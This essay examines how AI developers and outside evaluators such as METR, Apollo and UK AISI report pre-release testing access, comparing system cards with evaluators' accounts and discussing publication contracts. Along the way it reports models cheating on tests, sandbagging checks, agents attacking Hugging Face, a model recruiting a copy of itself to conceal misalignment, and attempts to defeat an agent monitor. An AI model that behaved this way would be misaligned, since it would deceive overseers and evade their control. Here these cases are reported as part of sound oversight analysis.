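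The Sol access list also seems to have gaps. Later in the post, METR mentions benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents that OpenAI shared with it, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. The scores and the reports aren't on the list, unless they came with the questionnaire answers. They should have been, because both affected METR's conclusions.

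UK AISI's disclosures changed in a similar way. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gave the start date and length of its testing. Eight months later, its text on Claude Opus 5 described the testing conditions in far more detail. UK AISI allowed the model 100 million tokens per attempt in simulated attacks on computer networks. In separate tests for misalignment, it had full access to the chain of thought and ran the model without external classifiers. It gave no dates for either set of tests. Anthropic printed both texts verbatim, so UK AISI itself left the dates out, though it may have had reasons for doing so.

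The amount of detail also varies by document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators that tested the model before release. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model adds that external testing supported the company's own conclusion about the model's AI research abilities. METR's text in the card gives the details a reader would need to weigh that support. METR called its evaluation preliminary, based the capability testing on five tasks, and did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

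In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic said its aim was to close the gap between what outside evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands, which API access alone could not do.

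METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later and drew on much more internal information than METR's pre-release tests. METR's list of past risk assessments includes one that ran from August to October 2026, presumably this one. If so, it lasted far longer than any test in the table. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers know roughly when METR did the work but cannot see much of what it relied on. For GPT-5.6 Sol, readers can see more of what the testing relied on but know less about when it took place.

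### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had received before release. The five possible answers ranged from under one week to over five weeks. OpenAI's answer was over two weeks, which fits the 15 days it reported for o3. Zhipu AI's answer was over three weeks, but it declined to name its evaluators.

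Zhipu's answers are hard to reconcile. The company confirmed that it had commissioned outside testing and that an evaluator had received more than three weeks of access, but it also wrote that it "intend[ed] to share" its model with independent organisations, which suggests it had not yet done so. This may just be loose wording, but outsiders can't tell without the evaluators' names.

The Future of Life Institute published a further set of company answers in late 2025. OpenAI reported more than two and up to three weeks of access for GPT-5, Google DeepMind more than three and up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok-4. OpenAI named nine testing organisations or platforms. Google DeepMind and xAI named none, which makes their longer reported access harder to check.

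If xAI's answer is accurate, its evaluator had at least 25 business days, more than the 20-day maximum that Charnock and colleagues found in public information. Google DeepMind gave a range of 15 to 25 business days, which doesn't show whether it met the 20-day benchmark. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the Institute's record contains no confirmation from a tester. The compilation by miclchen, made months later, has no entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro or any xAI model.

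xAI had also told the July survey that it commissioned no independent testing of this kind. The later answer concerns Grok-4, so the two may refer to different models and both be true. A single evaluator's statement with a start date would settle the matter.

Some of the companies' answers about depth of access were more precise. Google DeepMind said that its evaluators had black-box access to the "Preview 05-06" version with safety filters disabled, and that it paid them for their time. OpenAI and xAI reported giving at least one evaluator a helpful-only or base model (one without safety fine-tuning). None of the three reported giving evaluators fine-tuning access or access to a model's internal activations, although the July questionnaire listed both as options.

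Even an accurate answer to the duration question describes only the evaluator given the most time. A developer that gave one organisation five weeks and eight others four days each could truthfully choose the five-week band.

### Missing durations

The table includes only disclosed durations, so it cannot show how much time testers typically get. miclchen gives the same warning about the compilation, where twelve of the thirteen entries concern OpenAI or Anthropic. The other is Google's "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none concerns Meta or a Chinese developer. METR is the evaluator in ten of the table's fifteen rows, so the table reflects METR's disclosure practices as much as the access developers give. Even METR's own list of evaluation reports omits its summaries for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

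It is hard to tell whether including the missing cases would make outside testers' access look better or worse. An evaluator that felt rushed has a reason to publish its dates, so that readers don't expect too much of its results. That would make the access in the table look worse than normal. But a developer that allowed only two days has a strong reason to leave the number out of its system card, and an evaluator hoping for another invitation may agree to that. An average of the published figures would therefore mean very little. The record does support the narrower claim that some evaluators had about a week with a major model before its release.

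Comparisons over time are also unreliable. METR had five weekdays with o1-preview in 2024 and ten with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. That increase is weak evidence of progress because different companies made the two models, METR was testing for different things, and it had more time with GPT-5, which came between them, than with either.

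## Where do system cards and evaluators' own accounts differ?

For a handful of models, readers can compare the developer's account of outside testing with the testers' own. The two rarely match exactly. They may contradict each other, meaning that they make statements that cannot both be true. One may omit something that would change how a reader interprets the results. They may measure time differently, with one using calendar days and the other working days, or one counting the access window and the other the testing time. Or they may report the same fact with different emphasis.

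A difference favours the developer if it makes the testing look longer or more thorough, or makes the model look safer. Such a difference alone isn't evidence that the developer meant to mislead, because its staff may have to cut a long technical report to half a page in the last days before a release. Evaluators often write in a hurry too.

### Fifteen days or three weeks

OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It wrote in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) that METR's work on them "spanned 15 days". (OpenAI's website misdates the card 1 March 2024.) METR wrote in its own report, as quoted by miclchen, that it did the work "over only three weeks". The Decoder also described a three-week evaluation in *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

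Three weeks contain 15 working days, so the figures agree if OpenAI left out weekends. It probably did, but "spanned" usually refers to calendar days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, the two accounts differ by almost a week, perhaps because METR included time it spent on analysis after it had finished using the models. Start and end dates would have settled the question.

Either way, OpenAI published the figure that sounds shorter. A company trying to exaggerate its outside testing would have written "three weeks", and METR's account would have supported it. Four months later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that METR's evaluation "spanned 3 weeks", and METR gave the same length. The choice of units in the earlier card therefore looks accidental.

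Accounts of the testing time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ in a similar way. According to miclchen's quotation from the system card, UK AISI received access to an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, seven days before Anthropic released the model on 29 September. According to a later paper that miclchen also quotes, cited only as "Stein et al.", Apollo and UK AISI had "less than a week" to evaluate the model.

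The two descriptions are compatible. UK AISI had access for seven days before the release, but both dates were Mondays, so only five of those were working days, and it had to finish early enough for Anthropic to add its results to the card. "Less than a week" is therefore a fair description of the testing time. The seven-day figure makes Anthropic look slightly better. But Anthropic published a date, which is more useful than a rounded duration, and acknowledged giving the testers "fairly short notice", so readers of the card could have worked out that the testing was brief.

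This comparison is weaker than the one for o3 because the shorter figure comes from a footnote in someone else's paper. Unless its authors took part in the testing, the footnote is a second-hand account of what Apollo and UK AISI experienced.

### The Financial Times report

The most serious public complaint about testing time came from anonymous sources. On 11 April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. It reported that testers had days to evaluate OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that they sometimes had less than a week. TechBriefly (2025) quotes one person who was testing o3 at the time and called the change "a recipe for disaster".

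This can be consistent with OpenAI's system card, even though METR had at least 15 days, because METR was only one of five outside organisations that OpenAI named in the card. The others were Apollo Research, the US and UK government institutes, and Pattern Labs, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. OpenAI did not say how long any of these four had, so some of them may well have had only a few days. The newspaper's sources may also have been individual testers who belonged to none of these organisations.

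If the sources were right, OpenAI's silence about the other four helped it, because a reader could take METR's 15 days as typical. Outsiders can't check the sources' claims because they can't match an anonymous tester to an organisation in the card. An organisation that had only four days could have made the same point much more convincingly by publishing the dates of its access.

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI also pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. This is a reasonable answer for dangers that testers already know how to measure. A computer can run thousands of virology questions overnight, so comparing the testing time with the six months spent on GPT-4 overstates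 how much work OpenAI had dropped.

Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. According to TechBriefly's summary, GPT-4's testers found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. They might have found them sooner with better methods, but a tester with five days has little chance of making such a discovery, however good the automated tests are.

The Financial Times report also cited a former technical employee of OpenAI, who called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company would later change. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. An evaluator can confirm this only by testing both the checkpoint and the released model.

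### Which version outsiders tested

In its system card for o3, OpenAI introduced the section on outside assessments by writing that assessors received early checkpoints "as well as the final launch candidate models". In the part about METR, however, it wrote that METR "evaluated earlier checkpoints". Both can be true if only some assessors received the final candidates, or if METR received them too late to repeat its tests. A reader who saw only the introduction would probably think that METR tested the model OpenAI released.

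This ambiguity favours OpenAI, but the company corrected it a few paragraphs later. It arose because a general statement about "assessors" covered organisations whose access may have differed, not because OpenAI and METR disagree. OpenAI could have avoided it by listing the versions under each organisation's name.

OpenAI and METR gave consistent accounts of METR's testing of o1, an earlier reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. A commentator assumed that METR had tested the finished model, but METR staff replied that they had used an earlier checkpoint and that OpenAI's system card stated this too. Consistent documents only help people who read them, so a commentator who missed this line in the card might also have missed it in an attestation.

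In their joint report on the same model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave two descriptions of the version they tested that conflict if taken literally. Near the start, they wrote that they had assessed a pre-deployment version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. On the next page, they described the subject of the evaluation as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", but the public did not receive the version with fewer safeguards. The institutes probably meant that OpenAI released o1 on that date. The sentence introduces a list of comparison models, most with release dates, and someone may have added o1's date to match.

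The distinction affected the results because the early version made mistakes in using software tools and formatting its answers. The institutes ran their tests on a small development set, adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full set, made more repairs and ran everything again. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. In UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, o1 solved 79% of the tasks at the "technical non-expert" level in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 90% for the best comparison model. A reader can't tell how much of that gap came from the early version's faults.

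OpenAI's later claim that checkpoints are nearly identical to released models concerned different models, so the o1 report doesn't disprove it. The report does show that an early version can differ in ways that affect a test score. The joint report's description of the method also omits how long the institutes had access, an omission that works in OpenAI's favour. The institutes referred to a "limited period of access" and wrote that a longer evaluation could reach clearer conclusions. METR staff had seen o1-preview improve substantially after only a few days of work on the software around it, so the number of days would have helped readers judge how far the scores might rise.

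OpenAI's system card was clearer than METR's own evaluation about which GPT-5 model METR had tested. GPT-5 is a system that includes a fast model, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, smaller versions of both, and a router that selects which model answers a user's question. METR published its evaluation under the general name "GPT-5". When a reader asked which model METR had tested, Sato, who works at METR, answered that it was gpt-5-thinking, agreed that METR should have specified this, and said that OpenAI's system card was "clearer on this point".

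METR's omission could have misled people, because the models differ. In OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking. METR was assessing other risks, but its conclusions about one model still may not apply to the whole family. If anything, the omission favoured OpenAI by making METR's evaluation seem to cover more of the product than it did. OpenAI removed that advantage by naming the model in its own system card.

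A full record of the GPT-5 tests requires both OpenAI's system card and METR's own account. OpenAI dated the versions that SecureBio tested, labelling the ordinary gpt-5-thinking "July 13" and the helpful-only version "July 26". The helpful-only version scored 37.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 41.4% for the ordinary one, although a model trained not to refuse should normally do at least as well. The dates show that the two versions were probably different checkpoints, which could explain part of the gap. OpenAI gave no such dates for METR's work, but METR supplied its own timeline, which begins with a first checkpoint on 10 July.

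In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a paper on whether models sabotage safety research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues call the model they tested "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" and explain that it was a pre-release snapshot. UK AISI's text in Anthropic's system card also refers to an early snapshot. Because "Preview" is part of the name used in the paper, people who quote its results are less likely to lose the caveat that they came from a pre-release model.

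### Caveats and criticism

The clearest omission in any of these documents concerns METR's doubts about its own work on o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's warning that it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model take actions). METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

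OpenAI's summary of the METR report omitted this warning about time but included METR's headline result, that o3 succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half. The warning meant that the true figure might be higher. Omitting it favoured OpenAI, because a more capable model may also be more dangerous.

OpenAI didn't present the results as final, however. It included METR's more general caution that tests on a fully trained model allow only limited assurances about safety, and that evaluators may need to account for the gap between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do. It labelled the text as its own summary and linked to METR's full report. A careful reader would have learned that METR's score might be too low, but not that METR considered shortage of time one of the reasons.

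OpenAI and METR also gave slightly different figures for how often o3 cheated. METR had caught o3 trying to trick the tests, for example by replacing the timing functions in a speed test so that its program appeared to run faster. OpenAI put the rate at "roughly 1%" of attempts, while The Decoder reported METR's finding as about 1–2%. A true rate of 1.3% would fit both figures. OpenAI's sounds a little better, but the company also reported that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 out of 24 runs of one experiment, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the problem.

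OpenAI reported METR's criticisms more fully in the GPT-5 card. The card included METR's point that, if it had found serious risks, the best time to deal with them would already have passed when it received access. The risks METR was considering include theft of the model and misuse inside the company, which can both arise before the model is available to the public. The card also has a table listing METR's main assumptions beside the assurances OpenAI gave to support them, although some details of those assurances were redacted in METR's own report.

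The remaining difference is one of emphasis. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described two results of using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it "detected many cases of the model cheating". OpenAI's system card reported that a review of 789 runs had found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance, and it referred readers to METR's full report for examples of the cheating. Both statements are accurate, but the system card gives more space to the reassuring result.

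OpenAI also wrote that it had shared "all requested key background information" with METR. METR confirmed in its progress report that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence in the results. This supports part of OpenAI's claim, but an evaluator can find answers useful without receiving everything it asked for. METR could settle this with an attestation listing what it requested and what it received.

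Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar difference in emphasis. The executive summary cites outside testing as support for the company's conclusion, while METR's caveats appear later in the card. But Anthropic printed those caveats in METR's own words, so readers could correct the impression the summary gives without finding another document.

### Apollo's missing assessment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the system card's statement that UK AISI examined an early snapshot "over 3 working days". The figure is unflattering to Anthropic, and working days are the most informative unit for describing the testing. thezvi considered three days too short for anything except limited automated tests. This fits UK AISI's statement that its automated tests alone take a few days. thezvi also inferred that UK AISI's testing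 of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex consisted of ten hours of manual work.

Anthropic was less precise about Apollo. According to miclchen, Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, but Anthropic didn't state in the card how long Apollo had access. If Apollo had used the model until the day before the release, it would have had eight working days. miclchen writes that Apollo has indicated the real testing window was shorter than the time between these dates and the release. Eight working days is therefore an upper limit, and the missing end date favours Anthropic because readers who count the days themselves will overestimate the testing time.

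Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. It had often seen the model mention that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo would have needed new experiments to find out whether the model behaved differently when it did not suspect a test. Anthropic wrote in the card that Apollo expected these experiments to take "a significant amount of time".

thezvi concluded that Apollo had not received enough time to reach a judgement. Anthropic's wording suggests a slightly different explanation, in which the experiments were long and difficult. These explanations are compatible, since a long experiment doesn't fit into a short window, but they assign responsibility differently. If two more weeks would have been enough, Anthropic could have solved the problem by waiting. If Apollo needed several months to invent a new kind of test, a modest extension would have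 achieved very little.

The second possibility has some support. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in response to the episode that evaluators increasingly struggle to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is "merely responding to the test". He said Apollo was developing measures that would be more reliable when a model recognises a test, and was hiring people to work on them. Anthropic had met the same difficulty with its previous models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported that the model's internal representations of test scenarios as artificial had grown stronger during training. Anthropic could study those representations directly, while evaluators with black-box access have to infer them from the model's behaviour.

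Neither Hobbhahn's comments nor Anthropic's earlier findings include how much time Apollo had or how much it asked for. Readers would need both numbers to know whether the schedule or the state of the science prevented an assessment. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting that Apollo had declined to give an assessment. If it had left Apollo out of the system card, readers would have had no reason to suspect that an evaluator had tried and stopped.

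### How many differences of each kind

The comparisons above show eight differences between a developer's account and an evaluator's. The table leaves out the Financial Times report because its sources are anonymous. It also leaves out the unclear descriptions of versions in the o3 card and the joint o1 report, because each occurs within a single organisation's account.

| Model | Developer's account | Evaluator's account | Kind | Whom it favours |
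|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | METR's work "spanned 15 days" | Three weeks | Units of time | Not OpenAI, which gave the shorter figure |
| o3 and o4-mini | No warning about short testing time | "Relatively short time" | Omission | OpenAI |
| o3 | Cheating in roughly 1% of attempts | About 1–2%, as reported by The Decoder | Emphasis | OpenAI, slightly |
| GPT-5 | Names gpt-5-thinking | "GPT-5" | Omission, by METR | OpenAI, slightly, until its own card corrected it |
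| GPT-5 | Refers readers to METR for examples of cheating | "Many cases" of cheating | Emphasis | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Access from seven days before release | "Less than a week", according to a later paper | Units of time | Anthropic, slightly |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Dates of Apollo's checkpoints, but no duration | Shorter than the dates suggest | Omission | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Outside testing supports Anthropic's conclusion | Preliminary evaluation on five tasks | Emphasis | Anthropic |

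Of the eight differences, three are omissions, three are in emphasis and two are in units. None is a contradiction. Seven favour the developer, though several do so only slightly.

OpenAI reviews its assessors' publications for factual accuracy before they appear. The review may have corrected real mistakes, but it also means that if METR and OpenAI had disagreed about a date, they would probably have resolved it before anyone else saw the text. The lack of contradictions between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if OpenAI had not reviewed both.

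It is also hard to tell why the differences tend to favour developers. Any summary leaves out a great deal, so the number of omissions a reader finds depends on what they look for. Journalists and critics are more likely to notice a missing caveat when its absence helps a company than when it harms one. A developer that quotes a favourable result at the front of a document and puts the qualifications further back is following the usual practice in long reports. Eight differences are too few to distinguish these explanations from a deliberate effort to make the testing look better.

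The sample covers only two developers, and mostly their best-known evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the work of METR, Apollo, CAISI and UK AISI as examples of deeper access than outsiders usually get, and notes that access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before a release. The table cannot show how accurately Google, Meta or xAI describe their outside testing, because the comparison requires an account published by the evaluator.

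Evaluators could have removed the uncertainty about time for o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by publishing their first and last days of testing. METR could have resolved the GPT-5 difference by adding the word "thinking". Differences over caveats and emphasis are harder to fix with a form, because they depend on how much of an evaluator's opinion a developer chooses to repeat. Anthropic prints evaluators' own text in its system cards, which helps with these differences if readers reach those pages.

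## How free are evaluators to describe their access?

An evaluator's contract may bar it from publishing even the first and last day of a test without the developer's approval. Under one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an assessor may publish its work for non-commercial research only if it submits the text first and OpenAI approves it in writing. The assessor must also leave out OpenAI's confidential information unless it has written permission to include it.

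The definition of confidential information covers nearly everything in an access attestation. It includes anything about OpenAI's business, products or research that the assessor learns during the work, the assessor's own results, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An assessor that signed this clause would need permission to tell readers that it needed permission. (OpenAI has now made these particular terms public, and the agreement exempts public information.)

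Confidentiality can also outlast a model's release. OpenAI treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential, a term that includes versions and snapshots it never released to the public. Evaluators often test such checkpoints, so OpenAI could still control what they publish about the results after the finished model comes out. A second, more generous excerpt exempts results obtained from the public version and ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. Under those terms, an evaluator that received a model in July 2025 could disclose that date in July 2027, when few people would still need it. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual evaluators may have better or worse terms.

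The developer also has the final say over its own system card. The excerpts give OpenAI the right to approve an assessor's text but give the assessor no such right over OpenAI's. If a developer called five days of testing "extensive", the evaluator could object privately but might need the developer's approval to object publicly.

### METR's note on independence

METR attached a "Note on independence" to its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post because the company had shared sensitive information. In a footnote, METR described an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR reported making no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review.

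METR also warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's overall judgement of Sol's capabilities relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores, so OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from publishing it unless those scores were already public. METR was free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on public information. METR told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

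A check for trade secrets doesn't seem to need communications staff. Lawyers and engineers can do it, and a communications team normally looks after a company's reputation. METR's account suggests that OpenAI didn't use the review to protect its reputation. But readers have to take METR's word for this, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the account.

METR had worked under the same arrangement for GPT-5 in August 2025. At the time, METR noted that no other report on its website had required a developer's approval. On an online forum, Sato later listed what METR had redacted from the public version:

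- further details and specific language from the "assurance checklist", in which METR asked OpenAI to confirm its assumptions about the model
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about the interim report that METR sent OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. None of the items is a date of access. The checklist matters most for an attestation, because a small change in wording can alter what a company has promised. For example, a company that says it knows of no problem may not have looked for one.

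METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a case like this. Anthropic filled in a similar checklist and at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. (Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning.) When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, but it did publish the questions and how this answer changed, which was probably more useful to readers than a list of confirmed assumptions.

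METR wrote that review under a mutual NDA, and Anthropic made no changes to it before publication. Anthropic had also asked METR to judge publicly whether the redactions in Anthropic's own report were fair. METR found them justified on balance after considering their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) again assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, this time in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers couldn't see the redacted material, but they could read the opinion of an outsider who had seen it.

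### Approval, redaction and silent exits

METR negotiated looser terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

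The companies could still limit what readers learned. A company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved some of its non-public information for the report, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

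METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary editing. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because readers can't see what METR decided not to contest.

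In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That summer, OpenAI let outsiders study how the agents had behaved and agreed to a particularly useful term. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and its partner Redwood Research could describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

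METR used this freedom to publish what amounts to an access attestation. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back when they raised questions about the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had defined the period they could investigate, and that OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope.

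OpenAI had much more control over the evidence. METR had included over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. After the GPT-5.6 Sol review, METR had stressed that it had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. Here it could say only that its substantive conclusions had not changed, though the edits may well have made the report fairer. METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication.

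METR's current principles, dated 14 October 2026, include a right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. In its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

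| METR's work | Published | What developers controlled | What METR disclosed about that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation | August 2025 | Approval of the whole text | The NDA and approval; staff later listed the redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | October 2025 | Review before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| Frontier Risk Report | May 2026 | Non-public information; companies could leave silently | The exit option, and redactions METR considered highly relevant |
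| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | June 2026 | Approval of the whole text | The NDA, the approval and OpenAI's power to block some conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation | August 2026 | Non-public information, except the scope and terms of the work | Scope, terms, and redactions in agreed wording |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Non-public information | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |

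The terms have generally improved, but METR can't count on each improvement lasting. In May it welcomed the end of company approval for the Frontier Risk Report, but in June it needed OpenAI's approval again for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does dependence on access discourage candour?

An evaluator with generous terms may still hold back because it hopes to test the company's next model. One reader of METR's Frontier Risk Report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The evaluator may soften its text before the developer asks for anything, and no list of redactions would reveal this.

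METR's own statements support part of this argument. It described a wider version of the same pressure in the Hugging Face investigation, where it knew that its report might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. That is a respectable reason for restraint, since the public would learn even less if companies stopped inviting investigators, but it means that METR wrote the report partly with the companies' reactions in mind.

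Yet METR has published serious criticism of companies it depends on. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

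METR also began publishing its earlier reviews alongside its later ones, which makes such criticism harder to hide. In October 2025 it had published only its review of the final draft, which listed three significant issues. An earlier version of that review had listed six, and the number fell partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points. In March 2026 METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May it again published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original to readers. A company can still correct its mistakes, but readers can see what the evaluator found before the correction.

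METR's May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. METR had made that kind of judgement in 2025, at Anthropic's request.

Anthropic continued to work with METR after the criticism, announcing in October that METR staff would get employee-like access. The next month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. OpenAI also continued to work with METR. In October, two months after the Hugging Face report, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its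 agents. According to METR's *Updates*, the two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood, found several novel vulnerabilities.

This is good evidence that a developer will tolerate criticism of its reasoning and its security. It is weaker evidence that a developer would tolerate being told not to release a model, which is much harder to accept. In the 2025 review and in both reviews of Anthropic's automated-research sections, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low, though METR may have been right. Published criticism also can't show how much an evaluator held back, and METR has acknowledged holding some back.

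METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, which removes some of the pressure. It runs mainly on donations. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such donations stayed below half of its funding. It now accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR is also well funded, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

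METR can evaluate a released model without asking anyone, as it did with several DeepSeek models in 2025, but it can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released. Barnes counted free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and several companies also provide it for research outside formal evaluations. An evaluator that accepts OpenAI's payments may be in a weaker position than METR, because it could lose income as well as access if it offended the company.

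The pressure should be easier to manage for an access attestation than for a critical finding. An evaluator that volunteers that it had only four days of access may seem to be complaining, but the same statement would be routine if every evaluator had to publish its access dates.

### What developers need to protect

Developers have good reasons to review some of what evaluators publish. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the security reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, after three workshops with evaluators, AI companies and other specialists. Google supported their project at the defence think tank RUSI. They identify seven risks of giving outsiders access, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They want developers and evaluators to manage these risks with technical,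 procedural and contractual controls, because developers who worry about security tend to restrict access, leaving evaluators without the information they need.

METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that holds a key to an unreleased model, especially a model without safeguards, is a much more valuable target.

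Protecting trade secrets is the other main reason for review. In 2025, Anthropic redacted details of how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how they differed between generations. It cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of misuse, and METR agreed that the redacted details fell into those categories. METR also thinks that developers can share more when they know an evaluator will keep the information confidential. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It probably wouldn't have done so if METR had been free to publish them all.

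These reasons apply much more strongly to test results and training methods than to the conditions of access. Before a release, those conditions can be sensitive too. The date testing begins may reveal a launch plan, and thieves who learned that a small nonprofit has a version without safeguards would know whose credentials to steal. METR warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model. If they denied having one company's model and declined to comment on another's, a listener could guess that they had the second. METR's policy is also that staff shouldn't comment on AI companies based on non-public information, so an employee can't informally correct a company's account of a test.

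Most of these dangers disappear after the release. OpenAI let METR publish a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within two weeks of the last entry. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let METR publish the dates of its visits ten days after the last visit. Anthropic's review process left in the date when METR received Anthropic's draft risk report.

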